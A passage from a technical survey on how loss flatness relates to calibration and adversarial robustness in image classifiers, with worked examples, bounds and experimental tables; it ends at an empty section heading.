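The quadratic model assumes that curvature stays the same all the way to the boundary. Under logistic loss, curvature grows as the point nears the boundary because the margin shrinks, and it reaches $s^2/4$ at the boundary itself. This is 0.25 for slope 1, or 2.4 times the curvature at the starting point, and 6.25 for slope 5, or about 5,500 times the starting value. At the boundary, a distance of 2 from the starting point, the model predicts a loss of 0.58 for slope 1 and 0.0028 for slope 5, while the actual loss is 0.69 for both.

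For a large margin, the predicted distance is roughly $1.18\,e^{m/2}/s$, whereas the true distance is $m/s$. The model overestimates the distance by a factor of about 17 at a margin of 10 and about 1,300 at a margin of 20. The formula's "lower bound" is therefore not a lower bound on the distance to the network's real boundary. The same formula gave distances that were far too small when applied to the averages of Srinivas and colleagues, so it can err in either direction.

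Estimating the curvature with a finite difference does not solve the problem. With a step of length 2 towards the boundary, the estimate is 0.19 for slope 1 and 1.25 for slope 5, so the rescaled classifier now looks more fragile than the original. Using the margin instead of the loss helps. The Hessian of the margin is zero in this example, and the second-order bound that Mustafa and colleagues apply to logit gaps gives exactly 2 for both slopes.

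### When a larger slope raises curvature

Scaling up the logits has two opposing effects on input curvature, because $s^2$ grows while $p(1-p)$ shrinks. For a point at a fixed distance, the first effect is stronger as long as

$$m\tanh(m/2) < 2$$

which holds for margins below about 2.4. In the example, curvature peaks at 0.110 when the slope is 1.2 and declines from there.

Close to the boundary, at a distance of 0.2, increasing the slope from 1 to 5 raises the curvature from 0.25 to 4.9. Suppose that one image in ten lies at that distance and the other nine lie at distance 2. The same increase in slope makes the loss look 93 times flatter at the nine images, but the average curvature over all ten quadruples, from 0.12 to 0.49. A researcher would therefore conclude from the median that the loss had become flatter, but from the mean that it had become more curved.

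### Weight decay and the growth of confidence

Training rescales the logits on its own. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, enlarging its logits lowers the cross-entropy further. Morosini and colleagues note that in a linear model with separable classes, the weights grow without limit and the Hessian approaches zero.

*Weight decay*, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, limits this growth, so it should make solutions sharper. Granziol (2020) confirmed this for several kinds of network in *Flatness is a False Friend*. Granziol argues that the Hessian contains a polynomial in the weights multiplied by an exponential that shrinks as the loss falls, and that the exponential shrinks faster than the polynomial grows.

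The simplest case is logistic regression on handwritten digits. The top eigenvalue rose from 12.26 with no decay to 14.17 with weak decay and 15.84 with stronger decay, while validation accuracy rose from 93.48% to 94.00% and 94.08%. The full gain in accuracy is only 30 of the 5,000 validation images. But the loss is convex, so the result cannot depend on which of several minima training reached.

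The effect was far larger in a WideResNet on CIFAR-100. Training without weight decay gave a top eigenvalue almost 30 times smaller and a validation accuracy more than five points lower, although both networks fitted nearly all the training images. With batch normalization in evaluation mode, the eigenvalues differed by a factor of nearly 1,000. Weight decay does more than limit confidence, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of confidence, but the differences are in the expected direction.

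### Calibration error and sharpness during training

Morosini and colleagues tracked confidence and sharpness throughout training instead of comparing finished networks. They measured sharpness as the top eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix with respect to the weights. Their main experiments used a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, small enough that they could compute this eigenvalue often. They trained it on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and checked it on another 5,000.

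The comparison covered five optimizers, each at four learning rates. Gradient descent uses all training images at every step, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small batch. AdamW adapts the step size for each weight. Muon rescales each update so that all directions contribute about equally, which limits movement along steep directions. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for the small change to the weights that raises the loss most, then lowers the loss at that changed point, which steers training towards flat regions.

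On the training data, sharpness and expected calibration error (ECE) started low, rose together and later fell together. Their peak came near the *edge of stability*, where the top eigenvalue is about 2 divided by the learning rate $\eta$. On a quadratic loss with curvature $\lambda$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$, so beyond that value the steps overshoot by more and more. The correlations between ECE and sharpness over the course of training were:

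| Data | Gradient descent | SGD | AdamW | Muon | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.83 ± 0.08 | 0.84 ± 0.07 | 0.72 ± 0.07 | 0.63 ± 0.26 | 0.92 ± 0.04 |
| Test | 0.96 ± 0.02 | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 0.15 ± 0.15 | −0.10 ± 0.28 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |

A second calibration measure that needs no bins gave nearly the same values, so the choice of bins does not explain the pattern. Still, any two quantities that rise and fall at about the same time will be highly correlated, and successive points in one training run are not independent. The correlation between ECE and sharpness therefore does not establish that one causes the other.

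To look for a cause, Morosini and colleagues compared SAM with Muon and BulkSGD, two methods that suppress steep directions. BulkSGD removes the part of each update along the top Hessian eigenvectors. SAM kept sharpness lower than ordinary training did, but its ECE peaked at a similar level. Muon and BulkSGD had a much lower peak in training ECE, even though sharpness under BulkSGD climbed into the thousands. Lower sharpness was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for better calibration on the training data.

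### The average that bounds both quantities

Morosini and colleagues explain the joint movement through a third quantity, the average of $e^{-m}$ over the data. Their argument for ECE has three steps:

1. Within a bin, the gap between accuracy and average confidence is at most the average gap for individual images, counting a correct prediction as 1 and a wrong one as 0.
2. For one image, that gap is at most $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. If the prediction is right, the two are equal. If it is wrong, the gap is the confidence in one wrong class, which is only part of $1-p_y$.
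3. Each of the $K-1$ other classes has at most $e^{-m}$ times the probability of the correct class, so $1-p_y \le (K-1)e^{-m}$.

For sharpness they use the limit on the top eigenvalue of $A$ and assume that the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the weights stretches no vector by more than a factor $C_J$. With $Q$ as the average of $e^{-m}$, the results are

$$\text{ECE} \le (K-1)\,Q, \qquad \lambda_{\max} \le 2C_J^2(K-1)\,Q$$

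Their main theorem uses the robust margin in place of $m$. The robust margin is never larger than the true margin, so this substitution only loosens the bounds. The theorem is therefore not evidence that robust margins matter more for calibration than true margins.

These inequalities hold for any data, but they may be too weak to be useful when the classes overlap and the network makes mistakes. A misclassified image has a negative true margin, so its $e^{-m}$ is at least 1. With ten classes, the limit on ECE therefore exceeds 1 once more than a ninth of the images are misclassified, which makes it uninformative because ECE cannot exceed 1.

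Much more follows in the separable case, when the network classifies every training image correctly with a positive margin:

$$\frac{Q}{K} \le \text{ECE} \le (K-1)\,Q, \qquad \lambda_{\max} \le 2C_J^2K(K-1)\,\text{ECE}$$

If ECE is small, $Q$ must be small too, and sharpness can be large only if ECE or the Jacobian is large. The sharpness values in the thousands reached under BulkSGD would therefore need a large Jacobian once the network fits all its training images. Low sharpness does not imply a small ECE, since a network with a small Jacobian can be flat and badly calibrated.

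In the separable case, every bin has an accuracy of 1, so ECE is 1 minus the average confidence. For the point at distance 2, it is 0.119 with slope 1 and 0.000045 with slope 5. Late in training, a falling training ECE therefore just means that confidence is rising, and it is linked to sharpness because rising confidence also shrinks $p(1-p)$. Morosini and colleagues expected this link. They were more surprised by the strong correlation before the network had fitted its training data, which their upper bounds help explain but do not prove.

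A repeat of the experiment used squared error in place of cross-entropy. The second derivative of squared error with respect to the logits is constant, so confidence cannot flatten the loss, and sharpness rose and then stayed high. ECE also stayed high, but this was because squared error trains the correct logit towards 1 and the others towards 0, which softmax turns into a confidence of only 23% with ten classes.

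### Muon and confident mistakes

Under Muon, training margins became unusually large and training ECE fell almost to zero, while test ECE stayed high. This is because predicted and true margins can differ. Sharpness depends on the predicted margin, because the matrix $A$ contains no label. If a test image has a predicted margin of 10 in favour of the wrong class, its true margin is −10 or less. The image adds almost nothing to sharpness unless the Jacobian is very large, but its calibration error is nearly the largest possible. As a network becomes more confident on images it gets wrong, the loss can become flatter while test ECE rises.

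Muon was less exceptional in a larger network. When Morosini and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, Muon's test ECE was 0.065, between 0.061 for AdamW and 0.081 for SGD. All three had a training ECE of at most 0.003. SAM had the highest training ECE, 0.006, and the lowest test ECE, 0.020.

### CalMO

Morosini and colleagues then designed a training loss, CalMO (calibration with margin objective), which adds two penalties to the cross-entropy:

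$$L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_r\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \lambda_s\,\|\nabla_x m\|^2$$

The first penalty measures how much the predicted probabilities change when an attack moves the image from $x$ to $x_{\text{adv}}$. The second is the squared slope of the true margin with respect to the image. They call it the flatness term, but it contains no second derivative. They reason that a margin large only at the training images will not carry over to nearby test images. A gentle slope keeps the robust margin close to the true one.

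They set $\lambda_r$ to 0.5 and $\lambda_s$ to 0.01 without tuning and trained the ResNet-20 for 10,000 steps. The attack had a nominal size of 8/255, but it took three steps of 2/255 from the clean image and so never went beyond 6/255. The test ECE of CalMO, of its two parts and of two established methods was:

| Training loss | SGD | AdamW | Muon | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.081 | 0.061 | 0.065 | 0.020 |
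| With slope penalty only | 0.053 | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.016 |
| With attack penalty only | 0.062 | 0.039 | 0.052 | 0.021 |
| CalMO | 0.056 | 0.045 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| Focal loss | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.089 |
| Label smoothing | 0.082 | 0.059 | 0.045 | 0.067 |

Focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently, and label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one. CalMO had a lower expected calibration error than cross-entropy with every optimizer, and accuracy rose by 0.2 to 4.9 points. Training longer with cross-entropy did not close the gap.

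The two penalties clearly worked better together than separately only with Muon. With the other three optimizers, one of the penalties alone did slightly better than CalMO, and focal loss had the lowest ECE with SGD. A reader who only wants a calibrated network could use SAM with plain cross-entropy, which reached an ECE of 0.020 at 85.0% accuracy, compared with 0.019 at 81.7% for Muon with CalMO. Morosini and colleagues present CalMO as a targeted intervention, not a generally superior loss.

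The theory also explains these results only indirectly. Every network in the table misclassified more than a ninth of the test images, so the upper limit on its test ECE was above 1, the highest value ECE can take. Morosini and colleagues do not report robust accuracy, so it is unclear whether CalMO enlarged the input margin. They acknowledge that their bounds may not be tight and that the limit on the Jacobian may not hold throughout every deep network. They also say that their evidence comes from small image classifiers because measuring curvature takes so much computation.

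### Flat solutions that fit random labels

A flat loss can even accompany a network that has learned nothing useful. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, prove this for networks with one hidden layer and a single number as input. They place $n$ equally spaced points between −1 and 1 and give them arbitrary labels. For any $\gamma$, they construct a network that fits every label with a margin of $\gamma$ and satisfies

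$$\lambda_{\max} = O\big((n^2\gamma+1)\,e^{-\gamma}\big)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the top eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the weights. Leaving out the unknown constant, the right-hand side for 100 points is about 4.5 at a margin of 10 and 0.0004 at a margin of 20. If the labels are random, the network is confident everywhere, as flat as one likes, and useless on new data. Squared error does not allow this, because every network that fits noisy labels exactly is then sharp.

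In 2017, Dinh and colleagues objected to flatness on the grounds that sharp networks can generalize. They showed that one can make a good network sharp by multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant. Qiao and Wang later showed that flat networks can fail to generalize.

They also find a condition under which flatness is informative. A training point is uncertain if the network's output there lies between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. A flat network cannot bend too much between the leftmost and rightmost uncertain points, though the constraint weakens towards the ends. This limit is proportional to $1/(q\,p(1-p))$, where $q$ is the share of training points that are uncertain and $p(1-p)$ is taken at a margin of $\gamma$. The factor $1/(p(1-p))$ is 9.5 for $\gamma = 2$ and about 22,000 for $\gamma = 10$. As described at the start of this section,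 sharpness combines the sensitivity of the logits with $p(1-p)$, so low sharpness implies low sensitivity only if $p(1-p)$ is not tiny.

Proving good performance on new data requires further assumptions. The outputs must be bounded, the network must fit the uncertain region at least as well as the true function does, and its overall expected loss must approach the best possible value as the data grow, however slowly. Flatness then gives a stronger bound within the uncertain region, where the excess loss falls roughly like $n^{-2/5}$ for $n$ data points, close to the best possible rate. In simulations with 80 to 400 noisy points, gradient descent with a constant learning rate avoided the confident, overfitted solutions, especially when there were many points. The proofs do not guarantee that it always does so, and they concern performance on new data, not robustness to attack.

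### Sharpness and calibration after training

If confidence flattens the loss, the flattest trained networks may well be the most overconfident. In the workshop paper *Explicit Regularisation, Sharpness and Calibration*, Mason-Williams, Ekholm and Huszár (2024) varied the regularization of networks and found that none of the flatness measures they surveyed correlated positively with calibration or generalization. Calibrated networks typically reached sharper minima than the baselines did.

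A follow-up, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from ten random starts. For each start, every training method began with the same weights and saw the data in the same order. The averages over the ten starts were:

| Training | Test accuracy | Test ECE | Relative sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
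| No regularization | 72.0% | 0.186 | 34.6 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.108 | 75.1 |
| Data augmentation | 88.6% | 0.077 | 2,903 |

The flattest network had the worst calibration and the lowest accuracy, and two other sharpness measures ranked the three networks in the same order. Even SAM, which is designed to find flat minima, produced a sharper network than ordinary training. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that regularized networks learn more complex functions, which require sharper minima.

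Confidence is a simpler explanation for at least part of this. Relative sharpness corrects for rescaling between layers but not for larger logits. In the one-weight version of the example, it equals $m^2p(1-p)$ and falls from 0.42 to 0.0045 when the margin $m$ grows from 2 to 10. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that SAM implicitly raises the entropy of the predicted probabilities, making the network less certain. That would improve the calibration of an overconfident network and keep $p(1-p)$ from approaching zero, so the SAM network could be both better calibrated and sharper.

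These results are compatible with the positive correlations Morosini and colleagues found. Within a training run, a network that has fitted its training images has a low training ECE because it is confident, and that confidence also makes its loss flat. Among finished networks, the most confident ones tend to be overconfident on test images, so the flattest can have the highest test ECE. To find out how much of the difference in sharpness comes from the function's complexity, one could rescale each network's logits to the same average confidence on the training images and measure sharpness again.

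## Whether flatness with respect to the weights gives adversarial robustness

An attacker changes the image, not the weights, so low sharpness can protect a network only if changing the image has the same effect as changing the weights. It does in a linear layer, which is where the argument for a link between flatness and robustness starts.

### Turning an input change into a weight change

Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. If an attacker adds $d$ to the input, the output changes by $Wd$. The following change to the weights has exactly the same effect on that input:

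$$V = \frac{W d\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}, \qquad Vx = Wd, \qquad \frac{\|V\|_F}{\|W\|_F} \le \frac{\|d\|}{\|x\|}$$

An input change of 5%, relative to the input's length, thus has the same effect on the output as some weight change of at most 5%. For example, with weights $(3,4)$ and input $(1,2)$, the output is 11. Adding $(0.1, 0.1)$ to the input raises the output to 11.7, and so does adding $(0.14, 0.28)$ to the weights. If no weight change of up to that relative size raises the loss much, the input change cannot raise it much either.

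Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) give a short version of this argument in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* and warn that it oversimplifies deep networks. The argument applies to the first layer of a fully connected network. But a convolutional layer uses the same weights at many positions in the image, so generally no change in the weights is equivalent to changing one pixel.

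Researchers usually measure flatness on the average loss over a dataset, but an attacker chooses a separate perturbation for each image. A weight change that raises the average loss over 1,000 images by 0.01 may have raised the loss on one image by 10 and left the others unchanged.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

The early evidence for the link came from adversarially trained networks. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. The network ended with 84% robust accuracy on training images but only 43% on test images.

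Wu and colleagues measured flatness by moving the weights in random directions and plotting the loss on adversarial examples, which they generated afresh for each changed network. The loss stayed flat until about epoch 103, when robust test accuracy peaked, then became sharper as the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images grew. Wu and colleagues argue that earlier studies did not find this pattern because their adversarial examples were made for the original weights and were too weak against the changed ones.

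They then trained networks to be flat. Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), resembles sharpness-aware minimization but uses adversarial examples:

1. Attack each image in a batch with PGD.
2. Change the weights in the direction that most raises the loss on the attacked batch, by about 0.5% of the size of each layer's weights.
3. Compute the gradient at the changed weights, and use it to update the original ones.

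AWP adds about 8% to the training time. On CIFAR-100, it raised robust accuracy after the last epoch from 20.8% to 30.3%, but the best robust accuracy at any epoch rose only from 27.2% to 30.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from preventing robust overfitting, which early stopping also reduces. On CIFAR-10, adding AWP to five existing training methods raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.5 to 3.1 points, and the best resulting network reached 60.05%.

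Even in these experiments, the flattest network was not always the most robust. Of the methods that Wu and colleagues compared, early stopping gave the flattest loss but not the highest robust test accuracy, because it ended training before the network became robust on the training images. A larger weight perturbation in AWP flattened the loss further but lowered robust accuracy on both training and test images.

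### Measuring flatness in robust networks

Wu and colleagues judged flatness from plots. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, put numbers on it and included AWP in their comparison. Let $R(w)$ be the *robust loss*, the cross-entropy on adversarial examples made for the weights $w$. Their two measures are

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu\,R(w+\nu) - R(w) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\nu R(w+\nu) - R(w)$$

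The average-case measure uses ten random weight changes, each limited to 50% of the size of a layer's weights. The worst-case measure uses the most damaging change found within a limit of 0.075%. Both limits scale with the weights, so rescaling a layer does not affect the result. A low value on either measure means the network is flat.

Across all the CIFAR-10 networks tested, the correlation with robust loss on test images was 0.85 for average-case flatness and 0.54 for worst-case flatness. The table shows some of the networks, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack. TRADES penalizes differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images, Entropy-SGD steers training towards flat regions, and SiLU is a smooth activation.

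| Adversarial training with | Robust accuracy, last epoch | Average-case loss increase | Worst-case loss increase | Robust accuracy, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 51.1% | 0.32 | 1.20 | 51.1% |
| AWP | 45.7% | 0.35 | 2.68 | 46.4% |
| TRADES | 43.3% | 0.57 | 2.25 | 46.6% |
| Entropy-SGD | 41.4% | 0.28 | 1.80 | 43.1% |
| SiLU | 40.0% | 1.71 | 4.20 | 46.3% |
| No addition | 37.2% | 1.21 | 6.48 | 45.4% |

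After the last epoch, AWP was 8.5 points more accurate under attack than plain adversarial training, but with early stopping it was one point more accurate. Entropy-SGD produced the flattest network by the average-case measure, but with early stopping it had the lowest robust accuracy. Flatness was measured after the last epoch, and early stopping also makes networks flatter, so the early-stopping results in the last column do not contradict the correlation, but they suggest that it mostly reflects how badly each network overfitted.

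The correlation of 0.85 also concerns robust loss, which is only weakly related to robust accuracy. Stutz and colleagues found that when robust loss is above about 2.3, the loss from guessing at random among ten classes, lowering it mostly makes wrong predictions less confident. Label smoothing, for example, reduced robust loss during overfitting but raised robust accuracy by only 1.6 points. Larger logits can increase both the loss on wrong predictions and its sensitivity to the weights, so differences in confidence may explain part of the correlation.

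More fundamentally, both groups measured the flatness of the robust loss, which is computed on images that have already been attacked. Stutz and colleagues say that one cannot expect flatness of the ordinary loss to correlate with robustness. The two groups' results therefore help explain why some adversarially trained networks are more robust than others, but they do not show that flatness makes an ordinarily trained network robust.

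Later findings are less favourable. According to Walter and colleagues, studies from 2022 and 2023 found that sharpness often reflects the training settings more than how well a network generalizes. They also cite Kanai and others, who found in 2023 that making the loss smooth with respect to the image often makes it less flat with respect to the weights.

### The rescaling objection

Stutz and colleagues also measured the top eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the weights. It was 1,990 for their baseline, 505 after they scaled the weights up and 7,936 after they scaled them down, although the three networks were equally robust. The eigenvalue did not correlate with robustness across networks either.

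Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, had raised this objection to flatness as a sign of good generalization. A two-layer ReLU network with one weight per layer is enough to show it:

$$z(x) = w_2\,\text{ReLU}(w_1x)$$

In the network $f(x) = w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$, multiplying $w_1$ by 10 and dividing $w_2$ by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(10z) = 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. The predictions and adversarial examples therefore stay the same, but the curvature of the loss changes. For an input of 1 with a logit of 1 for the correct class, the second derivative of the two-class loss is $w_2^2c$ with respect to $w_1$ and $w_1^2c$ with respect to $w_2$, where $c = p(1-p) = 0.197$. The rescaling divides the first by 100 and multiplies the second by 100.

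| $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Hessian trace, both layers | Hessian trace, second layer | Relative sharpness, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 19.7 | 19.7 | 0.197 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 19.7 | 0.002 | 0.197 |

Rescaling can make the whole network arbitrarily sharp, and a single layer arbitrarily sharp or flat. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) rescaled a two-layer ReLU network and found that the Hessian's eigenvalues changed, but the connection between its top eigenvectors and the decision boundary did not.

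In *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Petzka, Adilova and colleagues (2019) responded with relative sharpness, shown in the last column. This measure multiplies the Hessian trace by the squared weight norm, so it stays the same when a layer's weights shrink by a factor of 10 and its trace grows by a factor of 100. The simple version can still change under other operations of this kind, such as rescaling individual units instead of a whole layer.

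A measure that is unaffected by rescaling is not necessarily informative. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) notes that measures with the same invariance can differ in how closely they track generalization. Relative sharpness still falls as confidence rises.

### From the weights of the last layer to the image

Walter and colleagues use relative sharpness to build a formal link to robustness. They measure it at the last layer, where the exact Hessian formula gives a simple expression. For one image with features $\mathbf{h}$, last-layer weights $W$ and predicted probabilities $p_j$, relative sharpness is

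$$S_{\text{rel}} = \|W\|_F^2\;\|\mathbf{h}\|^2\,\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

The three factors are the size of the weights, the size of the features and the network's uncertainty. With ten classes, the uncertainty is 0.9 if all classes are equally likely and close to zero if the network is confident. For two classes with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, features $(1,2)$ and weight rows $(0.139, 0.277)$ and $(-0.139, -0.277)$, relative sharpness is 0.192 × 5 × 0.32, or 0.31.

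They justify the focus on the last layer by tracing the curvature backwards through a ReLU network. Away from kinks, earlier layers add no curvature of their own, so if the curvature is zero at the logits, it is zero in every layer. Earlier layers can still have more curvature than the last, because large weights can amplify it on the way back. The argument also does not cover transformers, whose attention layers add curvature.

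The link from weights to images has three steps:

1. **Image to features.** If the layers before the last have a Lipschitz constant of $\kappa$ (they stretch no distance by more than that factor), a perturbation of length $\rho$ moves the features by at most $\kappa\rho$. If the feature vector has a length of at least $r$, its relative change $\Delta$ is at most $\kappa\rho/r$.
2. **Features to weights.** The features enter a linear layer, so a relative change of $\Delta$ in the features has the same effect as a change of at most that relative size in $W$.
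3. **Weights to loss.** A Taylor expansion then bounds the change in the loss by

$$\Delta\,\|W\|_F\,\|\nabla_W L\|_F + \frac{\Delta^2}{2}S_{\text{rel}} + \text{a third-order remainder}$$

Walter and colleagues drop the first term on the grounds that the gradient is zero at a minimum. They then bound the remainder for $K$ classes and $q$ features, assuming that every image has a length of at most 1:

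$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \le \frac{\kappa^2\rho^2}{2r^2}\,S_{\text{rel}} + \frac{\kappa^6\rho^3}{24\,r^3}\,Kq$$

The second term does not contain the sharpness at all. Even a perfectly flat last layer therefore guarantees only a limited distance. If $\varepsilon$ is the rise in loss that one will tolerate, this distance is

$$\rho_{\max} = \frac{r}{\kappa^2}\left(\frac{24\,\varepsilon}{Kq}\right)^{1/3}$$

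For ten classes, 512 features, $r = 1$, $\kappa = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the guaranteed distance is 0.0013. A typical CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 30 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, so scaling it to length 1 reduces the common $\ell_2$ attack size of 0.5 to about 0.017, which is about 13 times the guaranteed distance. Walter and colleagues say they do not intend the bound as a tight guarantee.

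The bound concerns the loss, so it rules out a changed prediction only if the tolerated rise in loss is below the slack at that image. Walter and colleagues state that the guaranteed distance grows with the cube root of $1/S_{\text{rel}}$ as the network gets flatter, but solving the inequality gives a square root where its first term dominates and no dependence on sharpness where the second term dominates.

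### Rescaling a trained network

Walter and colleagues tested the theory without retraining by multiplying the last-layer weights of trained networks by a factor $s$ between 0.25 and 50. A large factor makes the network more confident, and therefore flatter, without changing its predicted classes. Their main results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and they report similar results for three other architectures and for CIFAR-100.

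Walter and colleagues first used a weak $\ell_2$ attack that moved each image by 0.001 in each of 25 steps and left 90.33% of the test images correctly classified. As the theory predicts, the loss rose less in the flatter networks. With $s = 50$, the loss on an example image stayed almost constant for many steps and then rose sharply. They call the constant region a *basin*. Images with lower relative sharpness tended to have wider basins, though the trend was less clear on CIFAR-100.

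The loss rises suddenly because a large scaling factor $s$ flattens it where the prediction is correct and steepens it where the prediction is wrong. Suppose that the true margin in a two-class network falls steadily along the attack. With $s = 50$, the loss is 0.007 where the original margin is 0.1 and 5.007 where it is −0.1. The basin therefore ends near the point where the prediction changes, and further scaling cannot widen it much.

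The correlation between sharpness and basin width is measured across images within one network. The weight norm is the same for every image, so much of the variation in relative sharpness comes from confidence. Ngnawé and colleagues similarly found that a larger predicted margin often goes with a larger input margin, although they tested only robust networks.

Sharpness was much less useful for comparing networks. Walter and colleagues repeated the experiment on an adversarially trained ResNet, using an attack that reached 20 times as far because the basins were so much wider. The Hessian trace was about 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary network, so the far more robust network was, if anything, slightly sharper. They attribute this to its lower confidence.

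Under a ten-step PGD attack with an $\ell_\infty$ size of 8/255, the ordinary ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 0% at the original scale and 93% with $s = 100$, equal to its clean accuracy. But the scaled networks also misclassified all the adversarial examples made for the original network, so the apparent robustness was due to gradient masking.

Rounding probably explains much of this failure. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, and in exact arithmetic, scaling the logits of a two-class network would not change those signs. But with $s = 100$, a margin of 5 becomes 500, and the computed gradient of a correct prediction rounds to exactly zero.

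### The uncanny valley

Walter and colleagues ran a stronger attack, ten steps of PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ size of 8/255, and measured relative sharpness after each step. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose at first and peaked around the third step, near the point where the prediction changed. It then fell almost to zero while the loss continued to rise. The attacked images were then in wide, flat regions where the network was confidently wrong. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) called these regions "uncanny valleys" in an earlier version of the work, *The Uncanny Valley*.

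The third factor of relative sharpness, the uncertainty factor, explains the pattern because it does not depend on the label. If the attack moves the true margin of a two-class network from 4 through 0 to −20, this factor rises from 0.035 to 0.5 at the boundary and then falls to about 0.000000004.

Walter and colleagues also describe the gradients in these regions as nearly vanishing, but the cross-entropy of the correct class is generally steep near a confident mistake, and the loss in their experiment rose to around 40.

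Four earlier layers of a WideResNet showed the same rise and fall in sharpness. On CIFAR-100, the clean images were already in fairly sharp regions, but the attack again moved them to flat ones. The pattern was weaker in three language models, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco, where attacks on the prompt rarely reached a truly flat region. Walter and colleagues suggest this is because text is discrete and the available attacks are comparatively weak.

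Adversarial training moved the flat regions further away. In the 2024 experiments, Walter and colleagues trained WideResNets against perturbations of size 1/255 to 8/255. During an attack of size 12/255, sharpness peaked later for networks trained with larger perturbations, and for those trained above 5/255 it did not fall afterwards. With an attack of size 24/255, some of the adversarially trained networks still showed flat valleys.

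The valley makes some attacked images easy to detect. In a WideResNet, a single threshold on relative sharpness distinguished clean from attacked CIFAR-10 images with about 92% accuracy. Walter and colleagues call this result preliminary. An attacker could try to avoid detection by stopping before the image reaches the valley, while its sharpness is still similar to that of an ordinary image.

In the version published at ICLR 2026, Walter and colleagues conclude that flatness gives local but not global robustness. Low sharpness at an image limits how much the loss can change very close to it, but we cannot tell from it where the basin ends or what lies beyond. They add that for a network to stay robust over a larger distance, its loss has to curve sharply away from the data.

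### The missing first-order term

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, argues that even the local guarantee is wrong as stated, because it drops the first-order term of the Taylor expansion. At a minimum of the training loss, the average gradient over the dataset is zero, but the gradients for individual examples need not be, since they can cancel each other out.

The counterexample has three training examples, one feature and two classes. All three inputs equal 1, but two have label 1 and the third has label 0. The feature is the input itself, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. Weights of 0 for class 0 and $\ln 2$ for class 1 minimize the average loss by giving class 1 a probability of 2/3. With respect to the logit of class 1, the slope of the loss is −1/3 for each of the first two examples and 2/3 for the third. The three slopes add up to zero, though none is zero.

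Now move an input with label 1 from 1 to 0.99. The loss rises by

$$\ln(1+2^{-0.99}) - \ln(1+2^{-1}) \approx 0.00232$$

The bound of Walter and colleagues allows a rise of at most 0.000011, but the true rise is more than 210 times as large. The missing term, $\tfrac13 \times \ln 2 \times 0.01 = 0.00231$, accounts for nearly all of the difference. If the tolerated rise is 0.0001, the bound certifies every perturbation up to a length of 0.030. This perturbation is a third as long, yet it raises the loss by 23 times the tolerated amount.

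The counterexample disproves a guarantee about the loss, but its perturbation does not change the predicted class. It also uses identical inputs with conflicting labels, which are rare in most image datasets, but the problem does not depend on them. With cross-entropy, the gradient for a single example reaches zero only if the weights are infinite or the features are zero. As a network becomes more confident in a correct prediction, the slope and curvature of the loss shrink at about the same rate, so over short enough distances the slope still changes the loss more than the curvature does.

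### A shift that changes sharpness but no prediction

Opazo's second objection is that relative sharpness can change even when the classifier's predictions do not. Adding the same vector to every row of $W$ adds the same amount to every logit, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The loss and the decision boundary also stay the same, but $\|W\|_F^2$ changes. In the earlier example with a relative sharpness of 0.31, adding $(1,0)$ to both rows raises it to 3.5. Adding larger vectors can raise it without limit.

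Because of this dependence, two descriptions of the same network can receive different guarantees. The certificates remain sound, since a larger sharpness only reduces the guaranteed distance. Subtracting the average row from every row removes the dependence and gives the smallest value that any such shift can produce.

The effect is modest in networks trained the usual way. In five CIFAR-10 ResNets, relative sharpness started 10% to 12% above its smallest value, and weight decay moved it closer to that value during training. But some statisticians set one class's weights to zero by convention, which doubles relative sharpness on average over the choice of class.

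The shift matters more when relative sharpness is part of the training loss. Opazo made shifted copies of the five ResNets that had the same predictions as the originals but 100 times the relative sharpness. After one training step on the same data with the same penalty, at least one of each copy's predicted probabilities differed from the original's by 0.99 or more. When the average row was subtracted, the copies stayed practically identical to the originals.

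### The repaired bound

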